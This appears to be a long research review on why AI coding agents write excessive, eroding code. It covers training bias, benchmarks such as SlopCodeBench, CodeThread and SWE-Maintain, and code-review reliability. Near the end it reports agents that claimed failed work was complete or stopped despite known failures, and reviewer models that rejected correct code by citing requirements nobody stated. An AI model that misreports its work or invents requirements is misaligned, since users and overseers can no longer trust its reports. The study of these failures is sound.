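Some of the pressure towards length may come from the training algorithm itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an influential reasoning model from 2025. The model writes a group of *G* answers to the same problem, and each answer *i* earns a reward *Rᵢ*. GRPO then gives each answer an advantage, which says how far its reward is above or below the group's average:

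*Âᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − mean(*R*)) / std(*R*).

Training adjusts the model to increase the following quantity, averaged over many problems:

(1/*G*) Σᵢ **(1/|*oᵢ*|)** Σₜ min( *ρᵢₜ* *Âᵢ*, clip(*ρᵢₜ*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *Âᵢ* ).

Here |*oᵢ*| is the number of tokens in answer *i*, and *ρᵢₜ* is the ratio of token *t*'s probability after the update to its probability before. The "clip" function limits how much a single update can change the model. The term in bold divides each answer's advantage by the answer's length.

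Suppose a model writes two right and two wrong answers to a problem, one short and one long of each. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. The last column leaves out the factor 1/*G*, which is the same for every answer.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Tokens | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 1 | +1 | 100 | +0.01 |
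| Right, long | 1 | +1 | 1,000 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, short | 0 | −1 | 100 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | −1 | 1,000 | −0.001 |

Both wrong answers carry a penalty of 1, divided among their tokens. Each token's share is 0.01 in the short answer and 0.001 in the long one, so training discourages each token of the long answer a tenth as strongly. This favors longer wrong answers. Among right answers it favors shorter ones, because each token of the short answer gets ten times as much encouragement.

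Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and removed it by no longer dividing by length. They also dropped the division by the standard deviation. When they trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the rewards had largely stopped improving. The corrected version kept length under control and made wrong answers much shorter. They also examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm, and found that all five divided by length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from an earlier stage of training, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

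Other researchers disagree about how much the term matters. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that wrong answers ran longer than right ones in a small model trained with GRPO. It also describes an alternative, DAPO, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group. In the example above that total is 2,200, so every token in every answer would get a push of about 0.00045, up or down. But *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that right and wrong answers roughly cancel out in GRPO, so the bias has little effect. In a related algorithm, GSPO, right answers dominate and the model's answers become shorter.

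A more basic problem with the GRPO term as an explanation of unnecessary code is that the code people complain about usually works. It would therefore count as a right answer in training, and among right answers the term favours short ones. The term could still contribute indirectly if a model that learned to write long answers to problems it failed also did so on problems it could solve. The experiments by Liu and colleagues used only mathematics and didn't test this. Kadam, whose review runs to October 2026, notes that researchers had not directly studied how this bias or the one in preference training affects code quality.

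With test-only rewards, the formula gives no program an advantage if all four pass, because every reward equals the average. The model then learns nothing from the comparison, even if one program is ten times as long as another.

### What the model doesn't know about the project

A programmer who has worked on a project for a year knows roughly how many users it has, which inputs can occur, what is likely to change and which helper functions already exist. Naur would count much of this knowledge as part of the programmer's theory of the program. A model that lacks it may check for inputs that cannot occur, optimise prematurely for growth that never comes, or write a function that the project already has. Alvarez Vecino lists all three habits.

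Duplication is the easiest of the three to test, because researchers can check what an agent read before it wrote anything. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 75 tasks, each with about five rounds of work on a mature open-source Python project. In each round, the agent receives a new requirement and adds to the code it wrote earlier. A reference solution, written by GPT-5.6 Sol, calls certain existing functions, some from the original project and some from the agent's earlier rounds. The benchmark records how many of these functions the agent read and how many it called. Ma and colleagues tested four models, each in two agent programs, over 3,000 rounds in total.

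For functions in the original project, the results fit the missing-knowledge explanation. Agents that looked at more of the project generally found more of the relevant functions. Those that viewed at least 900 lines per round read 47–61% of them, compared with 35–42% for those that viewed fewer than 700. Agents were also more likely to reuse a function if they had read it. Even so, the best combination of model and program failed to call 24.3% of the functions that the reference solution used.

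The agents' failure to reuse their own earlier functions is harder to explain this way. The instructions listed these functions and encouraged reuse, and every agent read at least 98.9% of them, yet the agents called only 67–86%. Giving an agent the full source code of its earlier functions barely helped. Ma and colleagues conclude that reuse is limited by the agent's disposition to build on existing code, since it already had the information.

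Some of this avoidance may have been sensible. A failed round did not end the task, so some earlier functions contained bugs, and an agent was right to rewrite those. The reference solution is also only one way to meet the requirement, so an agent that didn't call a function may not have duplicated it. Ma and colleagues therefore counted duplicates separately, as cases where the agent skipped a function but called at least 80% of the functions that the skipped function calls. By the fifth round, about half of the tasks contained at least one such duplicate, and pass rates had barely changed.

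There is less evidence on needless safeguards. The overly defensive patches in Wang and colleagues' study are consistent with the model lacking information about which inputs will occur. But more information about the project wouldn't have prevented the padding in the header function from Entropic Thoughts, because the filter that made it unnecessary was in the same function.

### Planning and critique roles

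The same model can write much longer or shorter code for the same task depending on the system around it. The five causes don't cover this, because they all concern the model's training or the information it lacks. Many coding systems split the work among several roles, each a separate call to a language model with its own instructions. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Ashrafi, 2026) compared six such set-ups on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini each wrote one program per problem in every set-up, for a total of 1,968 programs.

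Every set-up has a coder, which writes the program. The other three roles are optional:

- An analyst writes a plan before the coder starts.
- A tester reads the program without running it and sends back criticism, for up to three rounds.
- A debugger runs the program on a few visible tests. If a test fails, it records the values of the variables at each stage, asks the model which part is wrong and has the coder rewrite the program.

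| Set-up | Median lines (GPT-4o / mini) | Median cyclomatic complexity | Median Halstead volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder only | 5 / 6 | 3 / 3 | 18 / 27 |
| Coder, debugger | 5 / 6 | 3 / 3 | 18 / 27 |
| Analyst, coder, debugger | 5 / 6 | 3 / 3 | 16 / 27 |
| Analyst, coder | 8 / 10 | 4 / 4 | 40 / 42 |
| Analyst, coder, tester | 8 / 9 | 4 / 4 | 40 / 49 |
| Analyst, coder, tester, debugger | 8 / 9 | 4 / 5 | 38 / 49 |

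The six set-ups fall into two groups, three that produced heavier code and three that produced leaner code. Ashrafi puts the gap between the groups at 50–130%. The heavier group's code had 53–60% more lines and 73–132% more Halstead volume, but its cyclomatic complexity was only 33–44% higher, which is below that range. Each heavier set-up differed significantly from each leaner one on every measure and for both models, and no set-ups within a group differed significantly. The same split appeared when Ashrafi kept only the problems that all six set-ups had solved, so long failed attempts don't explain it.

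The extra code didn't help the programs pass. Pass rates ranged from 84% to 92%, and for both models the two highest came from leaner set-ups: one with a coder and a debugger, and one with an analyst, a coder and a debugger.

One problem asks for the largest number in a list. With GPT-4o mini, all three leaner set-ups produced the same two-line program, which calls Python's built-in `max`. All three heavier ones produced the same ten-line program, with a type check, a guard against empty lists and a loop. The second function below is a reconstruction from that description:

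```python
def max_element(l):
    return max(l)

def max_element_heavy(l):
    if not isinstance(l, list):
        raise TypeError("expected a list")
    if len(l) == 0:
        raise ValueError("the list is empty")
    largest = l[0]
    for x in l:
        if x > largest:
            largest = x
    return largest
```

Both versions pass the tests. The guard against empty lists adds nothing here, because `max` already raises a ValueError when the list is empty.

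The clearest comparison is between the coder alone and the coder with an analyst, since only the planning role differs. Adding the analyst's plan raised GPT-4o's median code length from five lines to eight. A plan may well list precautions that the coder then implements one by one, but Ashrafi did not examine the plans. Missing project knowledge cannot explain the difference, because each problem is self-contained and all six set-ups received the same description.

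Ashrafi suggests, as an interpretation, that the debugger keeps code short because it repairs programs against their actual behaviour, but it probably changed too few programs to explain the whole difference in length. The debugger acts only when a visible test fails, and the analyst and coder already solved at least 84% of the problems without it, so it should have changed at most about one program in six. Yet three quarters of GPT-4o's programs from the analyst and coder had at least six lines, while half of those from the same pair with a debugger had five or fewer, so at least a quarter must have been shorter with the debugger. Some other difference, perhaps in the prompts, probably explains the rest of the reduction. When Ashrafi added a debugger to the set-up with an analyst and a tester, the code did not get significantly shorter.

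The study supports the conclusion that a planning role could make code longer, while a debugger didn't. It covers two older models from one company, on problems that rarely need more than ten lines, so the effect could be quite different for a current agent in a large project.

### Whether longer reasoning means longer code

Current models often plan their own work in reasoning text that they write before the answer. If a separate analyst can lengthen code, a model's own reasoning might do the same. Kadam's review found no study that had directly measured whether verbose reasoning yields verbose code. Xue and colleagues varied the number of reasoning steps, but looked at whether the code worked.

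Sonar's *How Reasoning Impacts LLM Coding Models* (2025) compares GPT-5's solutions at each of its four reasoning settings, using the same set of about 4,400 Java tasks.

| Reasoning setting | Lines of code | Cognitive complexity per line | Tests passed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 490,010 | 0.227 | 75.4% | $22 |
| Low | 561,325 | 0.213 | 80.5% | $47 |
| Medium | 611,112 | 0.227 | 82.0% | $64 |
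| High | 727,154 | 0.233 | 81.8% | $189 |

GPT-5 wrote 48% more code at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest. Some of the extra code may have been useful, since the pass rate also rose by more than six percentage points. But the step from medium to high added 19% more code without raising the pass rate. Pass rates were measured on only 543 of the tasks, so the extra code may have helped on the others. Complexity per line hardly changed, so the model mostly wrote more code of the same kind. Even at minimal reasoning, GPT-5 wrote more than twice as many lines as GPT-4o, so reasoning can't fully explain why newer models write more.

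In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 build the same web application six times for each combination of two effort settings ("high" and "extra high") and four versions of the instructions and tools.

| Condition | Median lines added, high effort | Median lines added, extra-high effort | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
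| Specification only | 2,200 | 2,150 | −2% |
| With a browser-testing tool | 1,804 | 2,458 | +36% |
| With a long prompt asking for polished design | 3,011 | 3,878 | +29% |
| With a short prompt asking for polished design | 3,268 | 3,620 | +11% |

With only the specification, the model built a more reliable application at higher effort without writing more code. All six runs worked on the first try, compared with two of six at the lower setting. The total text it produced also hardly changed, so it may not have reasoned at greater length. In the other three conditions, the model produced more text and more code at higher effort. With six runs each, the exact percentages mean little. The code counts include lines that the agent later replaced, so they measure how much code it wrote over the session rather than the size of the finished program.

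Ashrafi describes an older study that suggests the opposite. Della Porta and colleagues examined real conversations between developers and ChatGPT and found that prompts for step-by-step reasoning were associated with the most concise code. Sonar's figures are the best evidence that more reasoning leads to more code, but they come from one model and from a company that sells tools for checking code. A reasoning setting is also only a rough measure of the length of the reasoning. Settling the question would require recording the length of the reasoning and the code for each task, and comparing solutions that work equally well.

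### Whether vendors profit from longer output

Some programmers suspect a commercial motive. Alvarez Vecino writes that most leading AI companies earn more when customers use more tokens, and so have some incentive to encourage heavy use. He makes the point in one sentence and offers no figures or documents.

The first half is true of customers who pay by the token. In Sonar's test, the bill at the highest reasoning setting was more than eight times the bill at the lowest. The amount of code grew by only 48%, so most of the extra money must have paid for reasoning. In Mehta's runs at high effort, the browser-testing tool raised the median cost by 42% because the model kept rereading a longer session, even though the agent added fewer lines of code. Long code can add to rereading costs later, but neither source measured by how much.

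Higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean higher profit. The vendor pays for the computing power used to generate every token, and a customer on a flat monthly subscription pays nothing extra for a longer answer unless they reach a usage limit and upgrade. Wordy code can also drive customers to a competitor.

If revenue per token were the main cause, models sold by the token should write more than models given away for free. In Sonar's comparison of five models, GPT-4o, which OpenAI sells, wrote only slightly more per task than Llama 3.2 90B, which Meta lets anyone download. Two models can't settle the matter, particularly as they differ in other ways. Better evidence would be internal documents about training goals, or a case in which a company kept a change for the revenue, knowing that it made code longer but not better. The length bias in GRPO shows that training can also favour long answers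 by accident, since Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in free, open-source software.

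## How excess builds up when agents extend their own code

Most of the experiments so far score code once, right after a model has written it. In practice, users usually ask for more features later, and the agent has to fit them into the code it already wrote. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) built *SlopCodeBench* to measure how this affects the code.

### How SlopCodeBench works

The benchmark has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets an empty folder and a description of a program. At each later checkpoint, it gets its folder from the previous checkpoint and a description of features to add. It does not get the earlier conversation, so it can learn about its past decisions only by reading the code.

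One problem asks for a tool that searches source code, in five checkpoints:

1. Search Python files for an exact phrase or a text pattern.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too.
3. Match the structure of code, such as any call to a given function.
4. Pick out particular parts of a program and fix the matches automatically.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that scatters Python-specific code through the first version will have to find and change all of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth, while an agent that keeps each language's details in one place will have much less to change. The descriptions contain no hint of this. They specify only what the program must accept and return, and the agent chooses the files, functions and internal design. The tests can't reveal a design either, because they are hidden and run the finished program from outside.

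Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models on the problems in Python, mostly in their developers' own agent programs, such as Claude Code and Codex. The standard instructions were to write a program that fully met the description, and they included nothing about quality.

No agent got through a whole problem without failing a test. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints. It passed all the tests for new features at 28.1% of checkpoints, but at nearly half of these the program failed a test from an earlier checkpoint. The quality scores below therefore mostly describe programs with at least one fault.

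### The two scores

Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complex. Each function *f* first gets a mass,

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*),

where CC is its cyclomatic complexity and SLOC its number of lines. The square root limits the effect of length: if two functions are equally complex and one is four times as long, it has only twice the mass. Erosion is then

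erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions).

Suppose a program has three small functions, each with 9 lines and a complexity of 3, and one large function with 100 lines and a complexity of 12. Each small function has a mass of 3 × √9 = 9, and the large one has a mass of 12 × √100 = 120. Only the large one is above the limit, so erosion is 120/147, or about 0.82.

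If the agent split the large function into two, with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion would fall to zero, although the program would still make the same eleven decisions. The score measures how concentrated the complexity is, not whether the program needs it, so a program with dozens of unnecessary small functions could score zero.

Verbosity covers the wasteful lines:

verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) / (all lines).

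A line that both matches a pattern and is duplicated counts only once toward verbosity. If a 200-line program has 50 lines that match a pattern and 40 duplicated lines, and 10 lines are in both groups, its verbosity is (50 + 40 − 10)/200 = 0.4.

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules to find wasteful patterns, based on verbose code they had observed, accepted good practice and common complaints on social media. Some rules are a matter of taste. One of their examples of verbose code uses a list comprehension, a compact Python loop, where the built-in `filter` function would do, but many Python programmers prefer the comprehension. Rules aimed at agents' habits will also tend to miss the ways people waste lines, a problem that the measures of duplication and erosion don't have.

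### What happened to the code

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions per program with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Some increase is natural as a program grows, but the average complexity of each program's worst function also rose, from 27.5 to 69.

The clearest case is the `main` function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for a problem called forge. It grew at each of the eight checkpoints, from 38 lines and a complexity of 13 to 240 lines and a complexity of 92. By the formula above, its mass rose from about 80 to about 1,425.

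In the first version, `main` left the reading of command-line options to argparse, a standard Python library. By the last version the agent had thrown argparse out and was reading the options by hand. Users can write an option in two ways, as `--role admin` or `--role=admin`, and the code had a separate branch for each. In simplified form:

```python
if arg == "--role":
    role = args[i + 1]
    i += 2
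elif arg.startswith("--role="):
    role = arg[len("--role="):]
    i += 1
elif arg == "--scope":
    scope = args[i + 1]
    i += 2
elif arg.startswith("--scope="):
    scope = arg[len("--scope="):]
    i += 1
```

The real function had seven options, so it had fourteen of these branches. A short helper function could have replaced them all, and argparse already accepts both spellings. The code probably got this way because copying the last pair of branches takes only a few lines and can't break the options that already work, while adding a helper would mean editing the code for every option.

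Copying accounts for most of the growth in verbosity across the benchmark. Duplication grew by 96%, while the density of patterns flagged as wasteful grew by only 0.3%. Ma and colleagues also found agents duplicating their own earlier work on existing projects. Telling the agents to avoid slop made their initial code cleaner but did little to slow its decline in quality.

### Comparison with human projects

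Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same scores for 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They also sampled up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each repository's history to see how its scores had changed.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
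| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Verbosity gained per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Erosion gained per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

Human code gets more verbose over time almost as often as agents' code does, but more slowly and from a much lower level. Only 18 of the 473 repositories are more verbose than the average agent program. One of them, Hugging Face's transformers library, has a verbosity score of 0.45 because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. A very successful project can evidently have a high score.

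The per-step figures are rough because an agent's step is a set of new features, while the changes between two sampled commits could be a small edit or a year of work. The levels are more informative, but nobody asked people to write the 36 benchmark programs for comparison, and a new command-line tool might concentrate more of its complexity in a few functions than a mature library does. The hobby projects are some evidence against that explanation, since their average erosion is 0.33, almost the same as for the whole group, and popularity makes little difference to either score.

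Some of the recent human code was probably written with AI help. In the 321 repositories with enough commits before and after January 2024, the median rise after that date was 0.014 for erosion and 0.002 for verbosity. Agents typically added more than that in a single checkpoint.

### Newer models

Two companies' models moved in opposite directions over the releases that Orlanski and colleagues tested.

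| Model | Checkpoints with every test passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |

OpenAI's models improved a great deal and Anthropic's got slightly worse. Even GPT 5.5 is well above the human averages.

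All of these models are now out of date. Kadam ran SlopCodeBench on thirteen models that were current in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and compared their erosion with their scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 feature requests for real projects. The better a model did on DeepSWE, the less its code eroded, with a correlation of −0.97. Three small open models scored near the bottom of every agent benchmark, which tends to strengthen a correlation, but one this strong still suggests that erosion falls as models get better at programming. We can't tell from this whether the best models have reached human levels, or whether their code still gets worse from one checkpoint to the next.

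### Whether the mess makes later work harder

This matters mainly if messy code makes the next change harder. Snorkel AI, which helped fund SlopCodeBench, says it does, and that small changes to agent-written code often mean rewriting everything because that is easier than extending it.

The benchmark's own data give this little support. The lines agents changed fell from 97% of the program's size early in a problem to 30% late in it. The average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2 times from first to last, but the programs were also getting bigger. Orlanski and colleagues checked how well various measures of the code at one checkpoint predicted the results at the next.

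| Measure of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Density of flagged patterns | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Complexity of the worst function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the next checkpoint will succeed. Program length is a better predictor on both counts, as one would expect if agents have to read more code to change a longer program. But longer programs tend to come from later checkpoints, which have more old tests to fail, so length itself may not explain the correlation.

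A fair test would give an agent the same task on code written by an agent and on code written by a person. Two studies from 2026 do this, and their results partly conflict.

### CodeThread: the same issue on two versions of a function

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) ask the question in the title of their paper, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* Their method, CodeThread, starts from an ordinary benchmark task, in which an agent has to resolve a reported issue in a real project. It then works as follows:

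1. Delete the bodies of the functions that the issue concerns, leaving only their names and inputs.
2. Have an agent write them again from a description of what they did.
3. Keep the agent's version only if it passes all the tests for existing behaviour and hasn't already resolved the issue by accident.
4. Have the same model resolve the original issue twice, once in the project with the agent's functions and once with the human originals.

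Any consistent difference in step 4 must come from who wrote the functions. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the model worked on agent code instead of human code. It includes only tasks for which all four models produced a usable first version. The task counts for the first three benchmarks follow from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
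|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Twelve of the sixteen differences are negative, but many are tiny. Each difference in the Multilingual row amounts to a single task, and GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points on FeatBench amounts to two. The best evidence comes from SWE-Bench Pro, which has the most tasks and the largest edits. Three models did clearly worse on agent code there, but GPT-5 did not.

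Patel and colleagues then looked at the 454 cases in which a model succeeded on only one of the two versions. The model succeeded on the human version in 64% of them and on the agent version in 36%. Each model made only one attempt per version, so some of these differences are due to chance.

In a statistical model of the 405 cases with complete data, the two groups differed in whether the agent's version had changed how the code checks its inputs or handles errors. When it had, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high. The cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and length of the inherited code made no detectable difference.

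A small invented example shows how this can happen. Both functions below look up a setting:

```python
def get_timeout(settings):
    return settings.timeout

def get_timeout_safe(settings):
    return getattr(settings, "timeout", None)
```

If the setting exists, the two functions behave identically and pass the same tests. If it is missing, the first raises an error and the second returns `None`. Now suppose the next task is to show users a message when the setting is missing. An agent that writes code to catch the error will succeed with the first function and fail with the second, which never raises one. CodeThread suggests that the needless but seemingly harmless safeguards in the patches Wang and colleagues studied can do damage by changing what the code does in cases that nobody has tested yet.

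This explains only part of the gap. A language model judged that in about a fifth of the cases, the change in error handling had survived into the final program and was related to the test that failed. The statistical model also poorly predicts which version will win. It found two other signals, neither of them a property of the inherited code. The human version tended to win on easier tasks, and when the agent had added more lines in the second step to agent code than to human code. Those extra lines could just as easily be a symptom of trouble as a cause.

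### SWE-Maintain: real changes in sequence

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a longer and more natural sequence in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences from 50 real Python projects. Each sequence turns three successive changes from a project's history into tasks with hidden tests. Agents did the second and third tasks twice, once on code containing the developers' earlier changes and once on code containing their own. Five coding systems, each run with two models (GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), produced 1,996 pairs of results.

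All ten combinations solved fewer new tasks on their own code, by 5.6 percentage points on average. The gap was 4.0 points at the second task and 7.2 at the third. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the own-code runs did 1.8 points better, so chance probably doesn't explain the later gap.

The next step was to separate cases where the agent's earlier work passed its tests from cases where it did not. In the table, "Everything passes" means that the program passes the tests for the new task and all earlier tasks.

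| Agent's own earlier code | Pairs | Everything passes, on developers' code | Everything passes, on own code | Change in success on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

Almost all of the harm is in the second row. Once an agent had left something broken, it hardly ever ended up with a fully working program. This is partly because the measure counts old failures against the new result, and the agents could not see the failing tests and were not told to repair anything. But they also did worse on the new task itself. In the third row, the disadvantage nearly disappears.

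One of the cases that Pan and colleagues describe involves a library that reads lists of changes between two versions of a file. The first task was to let it read such a list from a piece of text. The developer wrapped the text in `StringIO`, which makes it behave like an open file, and the agent split it into lines. The two methods give slightly different results:

```python
from io import StringIO

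text = "one\ntwo\n"
list(StringIO(text))    # ['one\n', 'two\n']
text.splitlines()       # ['one', 'two']
```

The agent's method dropped the character that ends each line, so it failed the hidden tests. The second task required a similar ability in another part of the library. When the agent started from the developer's code, it used `StringIO` and passed. When it started from its own code, it found and copied its earlier method. Reusing existing code is normally good practice, but here it spread the fault, and the agent failed again.

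In 28% of the inherited failures, the agent had produced no usable change, so the earlier feature was missing rather than badly written. Another 26% involved missing or mismatched names, and in some of these the agent may only have chosen a different name from the developers. When Pan and colleagues looked only at code that ran but gave wrong results, the agents' solve rate on new tasks was still 4.4 points lower than on the developers' code.

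The researchers also tested whether six properties of the agent's earlier change were related to success on the next task, using only cases in which earlier tests passed. Extra length made no detectable difference, and nothing they measured predicted when agent code would hinder the next task. The one sign that simplicity helps was that, when an agent failed on the developers' code, it was more likely to succeed on its own code if its earlier change had been less complex than the developers'. However, they tested 24 such relationships, so one or two could look significant by chance.

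### Why the two studies differ

Most of the models did worse on the agent code in CodeThread, even though all of it had passed the existing tests and so counted as harmless by SWE-Maintain's standard.

Pan and colleagues' result conflicts with CodeThread's less than it appears to. They write that it rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point for agent code that passes its tests, which is true of the measure that includes earlier tests. For the new task alone, after they removed the few tasks that earlier changes had already solved, they estimate a loss of 1.1 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 1.6. CodeThread's average loss on bug fixes was about 4 points, just outside that range.

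The tasks also differed. In CodeThread, the second task always concerned the functions that the agent had just rewritten, so any odd behaviour in them was likely to matter. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks were unrelated to the earlier ones. An agent's code can also pass its tests and still be a poor basis for later work. In another of Pan and colleagues' cases, the task was to make a scheduling library run on a newer version of Python. The developer defined the old names once for the whole file, while the agent corrected only the lines involved in the task. Both versions passed the tests, but code that the project added later relied on the developer's definitions and crashed on the agent's version.

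Neither study really tests the kind of mess that SlopCodeBench measures. The typical developer change in SWE-Maintain was 17 lines, in a project of about 1,700 lines. Two agent changes of that size can't turn a tidy project into one with a 240-line `main`. Sorting by test results may also have removed the worst code, if clumsy changes fail tests more often than neat ones. So the evidence that bulk and complexity do no harm comes from projects that people had mostly written and kept tidy.

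This evidence also comes from agents, and neither study asked people to build on agent code. A person may struggle more with a 240-line function than a model that can read the whole file in seconds. In the Cursor projects that He and colleagues studied, where people and agents worked together, complexity did slow later work.

### Longer chains and stronger models

*Multi-step SWE* by Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) has the longest chains for current models. Its 69 tasks have 5 to 15 steps, and each step is a job of up to several hours, such as updating a program that runs Lua code to the next version of the language. Nine models each worked on their own earlier code throughout. The benchmark scores only whether the software works, or in some tasks how fast it runs, so it can't show whether the code became bloated.

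Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 57% of individual steps but completing only 18.5% of its attempts at whole tasks. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that came right after a pass, but only 14.1% of those right after a failure. Inherited failures could explain this gap, but so could hard tasks and weak models, which make failure likely at every step. Most steps also repeat earlier tests, so one unrepaired fault can make every later step fail. Zeng and colleagues plan to separate these effects by starting each step from a correct solution.

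In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it named a failing check or a missing feature but stopped anyway, typically with more than an hour left.

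## What models know about clean code and what they choose to change

A model that writes a 240-line `main` function can usually also explain why functions should be short. But keeping code clean takes four separate abilities, and explaining principles is only one of them. The forge program from SlopCodeBench, with its fourteen near-identical branches, gives an example of each:

1. State a principle: repeated code should become one function.
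2. Recognise a violation: these fourteen branches are repeated code.
3. Carry out a specified refactoring: replace the branches with a helper function when asked, without breaking anything.
4. Decide which refactoring is needed: notice, without a hint, that the branches are what most needs fixing.

Stating principles is easiest because books and style guides repeat them so often that a model can recite them without looking at any code. The other three depend on the specific code. The widest known gap is between the last two. In one benchmark, the best agent scored 70% when told which refactoring to make and 8% when it had to choose.

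### Recognising code smells

Souza, Santana and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Strict Rules*, asked four models to look for nine code smells in 30 Java projects. Seventy-six final-year computer science students rated 268 pieces of code, each a possible case of one smell, from 1 (definitely not a smell) to 5 (definitely a smell). An average above 3 counted as a real smell. The prompt for each smell contained four questions based on published definitions, so the models didn't need to recall what the smell was.

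The main score was F1, which penalises both missed smells and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × correct warnings / (all warnings + all real smells).

A perfect detector scores 1. A detector that flags every candidate also scores well, because more than half of the candidates were real for eight of the nine smells. The last column shows what that detector would score, calculated from the published counts.

| Smell | Meaning | Real cases | Best model's F1 | F1 for flagging everything |
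|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Class | A class that holds data and does little else | 17 of 29 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Large Class | A class that is too long or does too many jobs | 20 of 30 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Intensive Coupling | A method that leans heavily on one or a few other classes | 19 of 30 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Feature Envy | A method that uses other classes' members more than its own | 16 of 29 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
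| Dispersed Coupling | A method that depends a little on many other classes | 18 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Long Method | A method that is too long or does too many jobs | 25 of 30 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Long Parameter List | A method that needs too many inputs | 16 of 30 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Shotgun Surgery | One change forces small edits in many places | 16 of 30 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Refused Bequest | A subclass that ignores most of what it inherits | 10 of 30 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

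Souza and colleagues conclude that models are strong on simple code smells such as Large Class and Long Method. Their results support this for Large Class and Data Class, but for Long Method and four other smells, flagging everything would have beaten every model.

The models also disagreed with each other. Llama 3.3 found 15 of the 16 cases of Feature Envy, while GPT-5 mini found one. (These counts assume that the paper's results table has its precision and recall labels swapped, because its figures match the number of real smells only that way round.)

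Some of the failures occurred because the models saw only one class at a time, and nobody can reliably spot Shotgun Surgery without looking at the other files. Each candidate had only about three ratings, from students who mostly had less than a year of professional experience, so some of the models' apparent errors may be the students' mistakes. None of the four models was among the strongest available in 2026.

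### Reviewers that find faults that aren't there

A reviewer needs to leave good code alone as well as recognise bad code. If it reports faults that don't exist, it can make code longer, because meeting a requirement nobody stated usually means adding code.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short Python programs and asked whether each one met its written requirement. The models couldn't run the code. On average they rejected 42% of the programs labelled correct, and 61% when they also had to explain each rejection and supply a fix. GPT-4o's rejection rate on one set of problems rose from 26% to 73%. Jin and Chen sorted the reasons for 4,190 of these rejections and found few complaints about style. In nearly half, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, and in 14% it cited a requirement that the task didn't contain.

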